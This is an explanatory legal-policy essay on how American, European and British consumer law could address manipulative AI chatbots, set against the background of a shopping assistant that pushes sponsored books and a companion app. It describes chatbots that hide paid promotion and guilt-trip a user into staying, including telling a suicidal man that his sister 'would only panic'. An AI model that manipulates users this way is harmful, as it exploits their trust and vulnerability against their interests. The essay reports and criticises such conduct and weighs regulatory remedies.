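Suppose the bookseller removes every false statement. The chatbot praises the sponsored book warmly and accurately, and mentions only the real faults of the others. A half-truth can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression, but sellers have no general duty to describe competing products generously. Salvi and colleagues found that their chatbots rarely made demonstrably false claims and relied much more on showing greater enthusiasm for some products than others. Apart from the undisclosed sponsorship, much of that sales talk might be lawful.

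A "Sponsored" label would weaken the case further by removing the most obvious omission, even though most people in the bookshop experiment still chose a sponsored book when the books carried labels. The FTC could argue that a label doesn't count if customers fail to understand it. That would be a good argument against an inconspicuous label, but it wouldn't help when a customer understands exactly who paid and follows the advice anyway.

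The unfairness standard adds little here. The loss on one book is trivial, though the FTC can treat a small loss to many people as substantial. If the sponsored book is as good as the others and costs the same, it is hard to identify any loss. The expensive flights that Wu and colleagues tested are a better example of unfairness, because each customer who followed the recommendation would have overpaid by at least $500.

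### The companion app under American law

Suppose the man says goodbye and his companion replies that it will be lonely and that he is abandoning it. The company could defend this as fiction. The man knows that the character is a program, so he may not take its loneliness as a factual claim, and the reply can influence him through guilt without misleading him. The statement that his sister "would only panic" is closer to deception because it is about a real person, and the chatbot has almost no information about her. But it looks more like an opinion than a product claim, and courts have not settled how the test applies to it.

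A deception case is easier to bring over the company's advertising than over what the chatbot says. If the company promotes the app as safe or good for mental health while knowing of serious failures, a regulator can compare those claims with the evidence without deciding whether a fictional character's statements can be deceptive.

Unfairness fits the conversation better, but each element causes difficulties.

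**Substantial injury.** Under the FTC's 1980 unfairness statement, risks to health and safety can count as substantial injury, but emotional impact alone ordinarily does not. A few extra minutes of chatting would not be enough, but keeping a suicidal person from calling his sister might be. Because the test includes acts "likely to cause" injury, the agency needn't wait for an injury, but it would need evidence that harm was likely. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show that guilt and similar tactics keep people in conversations, but they did not measure self-harm.

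**Reasonable avoidance.** The 1980 statement recognises that sellers can exert undue influence on highly susceptible people, such as cancer patients sold fraudulent cures. Someone in a suicidal crisis who depends on the app is arguably in a similar position, though the company will say that he could have closed it. The comparison does not extend to a cheerful user who finds the message irritating.

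A companion chatbot can comfort lonely people, so the result may depend on which benefits are counted. In the FTC's 2014 case over children's purchases in Apple's app store, the commission's majority weighed the benefits of the disputed billing practice rather than those of the whole store. Under that approach, a chatbot company would have to show that making users feel guilty when they say goodbye benefits them. It couldn't rely on the comfort they get from the rest of the conversation.

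The FTC can bring a case even when the user paid nothing, because the FTC Act covers free services supplied by businesses. However, the injury is harder to measure. The agency can add up unwanted charges from a billing trick, but it has no comparable figure for evenings a user spent with a chatbot instead of a friend.

### European law on unfair selling

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers all businesses that deal with consumers. It forbids misleading statements and omissions, including a failure to make commercial intent clear when it isn't clear from the context. It also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Since 2022 the list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertising or payment for a higher ranking.

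The bookseller's false stock count is misleading under these rules, and the hidden payment very probably is too. If a court treats a question typed to a shopping chatbot as a search query, the blacklist also applies, and nobody has to prove that the practice affected a purchase. The answer is less certain if the woman asks for general advice and the chatbot brings up the book unprompted.

The directive's usual test is a practice's likely effect on an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The test is instead the effect on an average member of a particular group if the practice is likely to affect only that group, the group is clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could reasonably foresee this.

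Its rules on aggressive practices are more likely to apply to the companion app. They cover undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. It also matters whether the trader exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The blacklist includes one appeal to guilt, which is telling a consumer explicitly that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless they buy.

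A character that claims it will suffer if the man leaves uses the same kind of pressure, although no one's livelihood depends on his staying. Applying the rules to him raises two questions. The first is whether an app he depends on emotionally has a "position of power" over him. The second is whether the company was aware of his misfortune, as the rule on misfortune requires. Its staff may never have read his messages, but if its software flagged them as a sign of crisis, the company would find it hard to argue that it did not know.

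The directive also requires an effect on a "transactional decision". The European Commission, the EU's executive, has for several years interpreted this to include a decision to keep using a service, as well as a purchase. If courts agree, continuing to use a free app could count.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A company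 that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The bookseller's chatbot would probably not meet that threshold. It deceives the woman and may change her decision, but a disappointing birthday present is not significant harm. A chatbot that uses the same methods to push a desperate person into a ruinous loan could meet the threshold.

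In the companion app's case, self-harm is plainly significant, but the company may deny that a tactic was "purposefully" manipulative if it emerged from training. The Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, and under its preamble regulators need not prove an intention to cause significant harm. It is less clear how purposeful the technique itself must be.

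The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not contain the word "purposefully", but its list does not mention loneliness or grief. The man's unemployment might count as an economic situation, and a serious depressive illness might count as a disability. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that legislators did not design the AI Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

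### Interfaces and the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, so the rule doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot or a bookshop that sells only its own stock. It might cover part of a companion app if the app has a public gallery of user-made characters.

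The article also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a new proposal would close this gap.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text before it can become law. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

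The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 EU countries, while keeping the directive's main prohibitions. Article 10 would ban all traders, not only platforms, from using manipulative interfaces. The proposal would also add ten dark patterns to the blacklist. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, writes that these include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The bookseller's stock count fits the scarcity rule. The companion's guilt-tripping resembles presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, but it may fall outside that rule if the man is only leaving a conversation, not refusing an offer.

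Two changes in the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would strengthen the case against the companion app. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal expressly treats continued use of a service as a transactional decision. They also welcome its recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable.

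The wording on vulnerability is still demanding, because a misfortune or circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to commercial pressure. A suicidal crisis would almost certainly qualify as grave, but an ordinary lonely evening might not, even though a company could profit just as much from it.

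Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including some interactions with AI. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀*, a draft seen by journalists before publication covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong use. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. That could help someone annoyed by the messages, but a user who depends on the character may be the least willing to switch it off.

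Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered switching such features off by default. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting consumers opt in. She also warns that repeated choices could frustrate people, as cookie banners have.

The proposal's most specific rules on AI, Articles 26 and 27, concern software that can make contracts for consumers. Dolejš explains that users would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. A duty to provide information is meant to stop these assistants from becoming "double agents". This would matter for a chatbot that books flights, even if the user approves each booking, but it probably wouldn't cover one that only recommends a book.

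Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission could impose them itself in large cross-border cases. At present it coordinates such cases but leaves enforcement to national authorities.

#### Chatbots that children can use

A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, addresses dependence more directly. Roeingh explains that its Article 14 would apply to companion apps and general chatbots accessible to minors. Providers could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They also could not use what a minor told the chatbot in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

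The exception matters because a chatbot without access to yesterday's suicidal message could miss the danger today. But Roeingh notes that the article does not expressly address model training, which can produce the warmth and constant agreement that the rule is meant to limit. A provider would also have to predict, possibly months in advance, when attachment will become dependence, and a 10-year-old may react differently from a 17-year-old. These protections would not cover the man in the example.

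### The British version

The UK kept rules like those in the EU directive after Brexit and moved them into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. They cover hidden advertising, misleading omissions and undue influence. The Act lists a person's circumstances as a possible reason for vulnerability, so a lawyer could argue that recent job loss or distress is relevant without calling it an infirmity.

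Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a business broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Before that it had to go to court. As in the EU, it is harder to say whether continuing a free conversation counts as the kind of decision that the Act protects.

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with illegal and harmful content, including encouragement of suicide. As passed, the Act covered search services and services where users share content with each other, but not some one-to-one chatbots. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

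### What the FTC and the states have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters and measure harm. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

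The agency went further in 2026 and opened a consumer protection investigation. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the subpoenas to both companies. They sought records on safety incidents and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported on 26 October that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

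A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law. The reported demands also cover much more than manipulation. Nothing in them suggests that the FTC suspects either company of secretly promoting products.

Kentucky is among the states that have gone to court. In January 2026 it sued Character Technologies under the state's consumer protection statute, alleging that the company had presented its app as harmless entertainment while characters exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. The company replied that users' safety was its highest priority and pointed to its restrictions on under-18s. The company's bankruptcy in October does not automatically stop the case, because federal bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit that enforces its public safety or consumer laws. However, Kentucky couldn't simply collect any money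 it won ahead of other creditors.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix reported for Tech Policy Press. Those eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and either assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

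The states' approach has a practical advantage over the families' suits because it doesn't require tracing one person's death to one conversation. To prove that a safety claim was deceptive, a state has to show that it was misleading and mattered to consumers. But a company can respond by making vaguer promises without making its chatbot any safer. For example, it could stop calling the chatbot safe for teenagers.

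European regulators have so far relied more on privacy law than on consumer protection law. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the app did not check users' ages. The decision addressed who could use the app and what happened to their data, but largely did not address the app's emotional tactics.

### Laws written for companion chatbots

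New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

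The law defines a companion narrowly, as a system that simulates a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a personal dialogue. An app without memory might not qualify. The law also excludes customer service, so it wouldn't apply to the bookseller.

California's SB 243 law has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it could cover a general chatbot. The operator must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they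 made.

California also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives people with small or hard-to-measure losses a reason to sue, although they still have to show an injury and a violation.

Neither law would clearly stop the companion's message at goodbye. The app might comply by giving the man a crisis number and reminding him that it was a program, and still tell him how lonely it would be without him. Earlier drafts of the California bill would have restricted some techniques for increasing engagement and required independent audits, but legislators removed those provisions.

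Washington State went further in 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. It restricts the use of manipulative techniques on minors, such as feigning loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship. Adults get less protection under the law. These restrictions are much closer to what De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps doing. Oregon also passed a companion chatbot law in 2026 and, like California, allows users to sue.

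A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots that promote a product in conversation to clearly identify the advertisement and disclose the sponsor. It also bars operators from using what someone types to target advertising at them. This ban goes further than disclosure because it stops a business from using what people say about their distress to choose what to sell them. But the law covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy, and people also confide in general assistants.

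### Attempts to override state laws

AI companies that operate nationally object to following a different rule in each state. Some members of Congress agree, and in 2025 they tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. A later attempt to attach similar language to a defence bill also failed.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. The order called for national legislation that would not override state laws protecting children.

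An executive order can't repeal a state statute. To override one, the federal government needs an act of Congress or a successful argument in court that existing federal law or the Constitution already does so. The exception for children would probably protect much of California's law if Congress adopted it, but rules for adult users would be more likely to be overridden. A single federal standard could make compliance cheaper, but it would leave users worse off if it replaced specific duties with none.

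### Would stronger disclosure help?

The simplest reform is to require clearer disclosure. A chatbot could state in its answer that a company paid for the recommendation, and show a cheaper alternative next to it. American courts usually accept a requirement to disclose plain commercial facts more readily than a ban on speech, so a disclosure rule would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

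A label may not change what people buy, and users already know that a companion chatbot is a program, so reminding them adds nothing. A useful disclosure rule would therefore specify what customers must understand and require companies to test whether they do, because a company could meet a rule about wording with a sentence that nobody notices.

### A duty to put the user first

Some legal scholars, including Jack Balkin at Yale, have argued that companies entrusted with sensitive information should owe duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. A duty of loyalty would forbid a chatbot from using a person's trust against them, whether or not they paid for the service. It would cover advice that is truthful but one-sided. It would also cover cases where a user wrongly believes the chatbot is loyal to them, which rules about false statements largely do not.

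Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, object that a company can't serve its users faithfully if its profits depend on exploiting their attention. The conflict is real, but it may be a reason to change how the company makes money.

A more serious difficulty is that loyalty is vague. It could mean recommending the cheapest flight, the most comfortable one or the one with lower emissions. Customers also don't expect a bookshop's assistant to send them to a rival shop. The duty seems most workable for general assistants and companions that invite people to confide in them, and least workable for a chatbot that openly represents a shop. Legislators could start with clear breaches, such as recommending a worse product because a sponsor paid or using someone's distress to sell to them.

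### Banning particular tactics

A list of banned tactics is clearer to companies than a general duty. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is a good candidate for a ban because it has little obvious value to them, and a tester can check for it by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue for broad European rules because manipulative and addictive design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement.

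Companies can adapt, however. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the message that kept people talking longest hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and used no guilt. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add new dark patterns to the blacklist without passing another law. This power would help the Commission keep up, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that it may raise a constitutional question, since Parliament and the Council must decide the essential parts of EU legislation.

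Broader terms such as "addictive design" are harder to apply. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the two European proposals are the first to use the term in the operative part of EU legislation. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement. On its reading, a rule against "excessive" use could also apply to a novel that readers find engaging.

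The objection is strongest against rules that depend on a diagnosis or a number of hours. It is much weaker against a ban on chatbots telling users they are cruel to leave, because nobody has to decide whether the user is addicted.

Free speech protections also limit what lawmakers can ban in the United States. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a law can ban false claims about how many items are left in stock. A chatbot character's complaint that it will miss the user is harder to classify, since it may be part of a story that an adult chose. A ban on emotional dialogue would have a better chance in court if it applied only to minors, or only after a user has mentioned self-harm, than if it applied to everyone.

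### Making companies test their chatbots

Audits could find conduct that individual customers can't see. An auditor could ask a travel assistant the same question a thousand times with the sponsorship switched on and off, then compare the recommendations. For a companion app, the auditor could use simulated users who try to leave, mention distress or ask whether to call a relative. These audits measure what the chatbot does, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that it injured a particular person.

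The sponsored rates that Maier and colleagues measured changed depending on which model did the grading, so a legal limit on them would mean little without rules for grading. Auditors would also have to test the finished product, not just the underlying model, and repeat the tests when the company updates it.

A large company can absorb the cost of all this more easily than a start-up. The EU KIDS Act would exempt micro and small businesses from monitoring their chatbots after release. That would keep their costs down, but a small companion app can be as manipulative as a large one. Legislators could instead scale the testing to the risk, with a short standard test for every companion app and fuller audits for those with many users or many child users.
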